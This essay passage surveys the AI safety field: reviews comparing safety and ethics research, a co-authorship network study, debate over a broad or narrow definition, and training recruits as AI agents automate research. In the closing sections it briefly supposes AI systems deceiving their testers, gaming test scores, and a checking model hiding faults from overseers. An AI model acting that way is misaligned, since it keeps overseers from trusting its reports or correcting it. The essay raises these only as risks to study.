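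Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reach a similar view in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of nearly 400 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They found a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems, such as how to make models harder to fool and how to understand the way models reach their answers. They worry that tying AI safety to human extinction drives away researchers who do not share that fear, misleads the public about what the field does, and turns people who doubt the extreme scenarios against useful precautions. Because many of the researchers most worried about extinction avoid journals, the review was bound to find less about extinction than a review of LessWrong would have.

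Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They started with 102,329 conference papers and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model judged relevant. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship, leaving out anyone with just one paper.

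Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between people on the same side. The figure would have been about 51 percent if authors who had worked on only one side had picked one another at random, so authors did prefer their own side. Safety and ethics authors were also less connected through chains of co-authors than they would be by chance. Within five links, 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety author and an ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

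A few prolific authors hold most research networks together, so another of their findings is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the two sides. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact is fragile because it depends on so few people, but with shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9 percent. Also, 51 percent of the 4,564 authors in the network had matched terms from both lists, which suggests that many regular authors already work on both safety and ethics. The study leaves out online preprints, and it cannot show whether people read work from the other side.

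Many ethics researchers think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now, such as those refused loans by a biased system. Some safety researchers reply that demands for justice are too vague for engineers to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call these reasons for staying apart the distraction argument and the scoping argument, and would like shared tests and joint conferences to bring the two sides together. For example, a model would pass one such test only if it both resisted attempts to get round its safeguards and treated different groups fairly.

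There is a good practical case for a single broad field. Methods for examining a model's internal workings can reveal hidden biases as well as plans, and researchers concerned with present harms and those concerned with catastrophe both want outsiders to be able to inspect companies. Researchers can also test their methods on present harms, which is much harder to do with a catastrophe that has not happened.

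The main argument for a separate focus on severe risks is that companies have less commercial reason to work on them. Companies will pay to stop chatbots from insulting people because insults lose them customers, but a disaster may never come. If both kinds of work count equally as AI safety, a company can cite its work on insults as proof that it takes safety seriously. Cancer screening displaced the founders' concerns in genetic toxicology in much the same way. Another argument is that methods that work on today's models may fail on a system clever enough to deceive its testers.

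Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept most of this. They want people to judge each effort on its merits, and a funder who does that may still decide that severe risks deserve most of the money. A broad definition therefore allows separate budgets and specialist teams, and it seems the better choice for conferences and professional societies. It would not settle the argument about money, which matters most to many people on both sides.

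### Recruits and research agents

Professions usually train people too slowly to keep up with AI. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length was measured by how long a skilled person would need, and most of the tasks involved software. The best public models had reached 27 hours. If the doubling continued at that pace through a two-year master's degree, the figure would pass 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Even if the pace slows, a syllabus approved before students arrive would be badly out of date by the time they graduate.

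A three-month fellowship avoids most of this problem, which is a good argument for the way the field trains people now. But it mainly teaches skill with current tools, which goes out of date fastest. Statistics, experimental design and accident investigation stay useful longer, and other safety professions already teach them.

AI agents are also starting to do the work that recruits are training for. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. A safety group can use the same agents to write code and run experiments, so it may need fewer junior staff per project. But it could also take on more projects, so the total number of jobs might still rise.

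An agent can try thousands of ways to raise a test score, but someone has to decide whether the test measures anything important. Much of safety research consists of such decisions, which are not "well-specified." Unlike a human assistant, a model used to check whether similar models are trustworthy may share the faults it is supposed to find, or hide them. People will have to check some of its work by other means, and the amount to check will grow with the number of experiments.

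People will probably be needed for assessment longer than for other work, because a parliamentary committee can question a METR researcher about a conclusion and hold that person responsible for it. But assessors usually develop their judgement by first doing the routine research that agents are taking over. Fellowships could give trainees an agent's finished study and ask them to find what is wrong with it.
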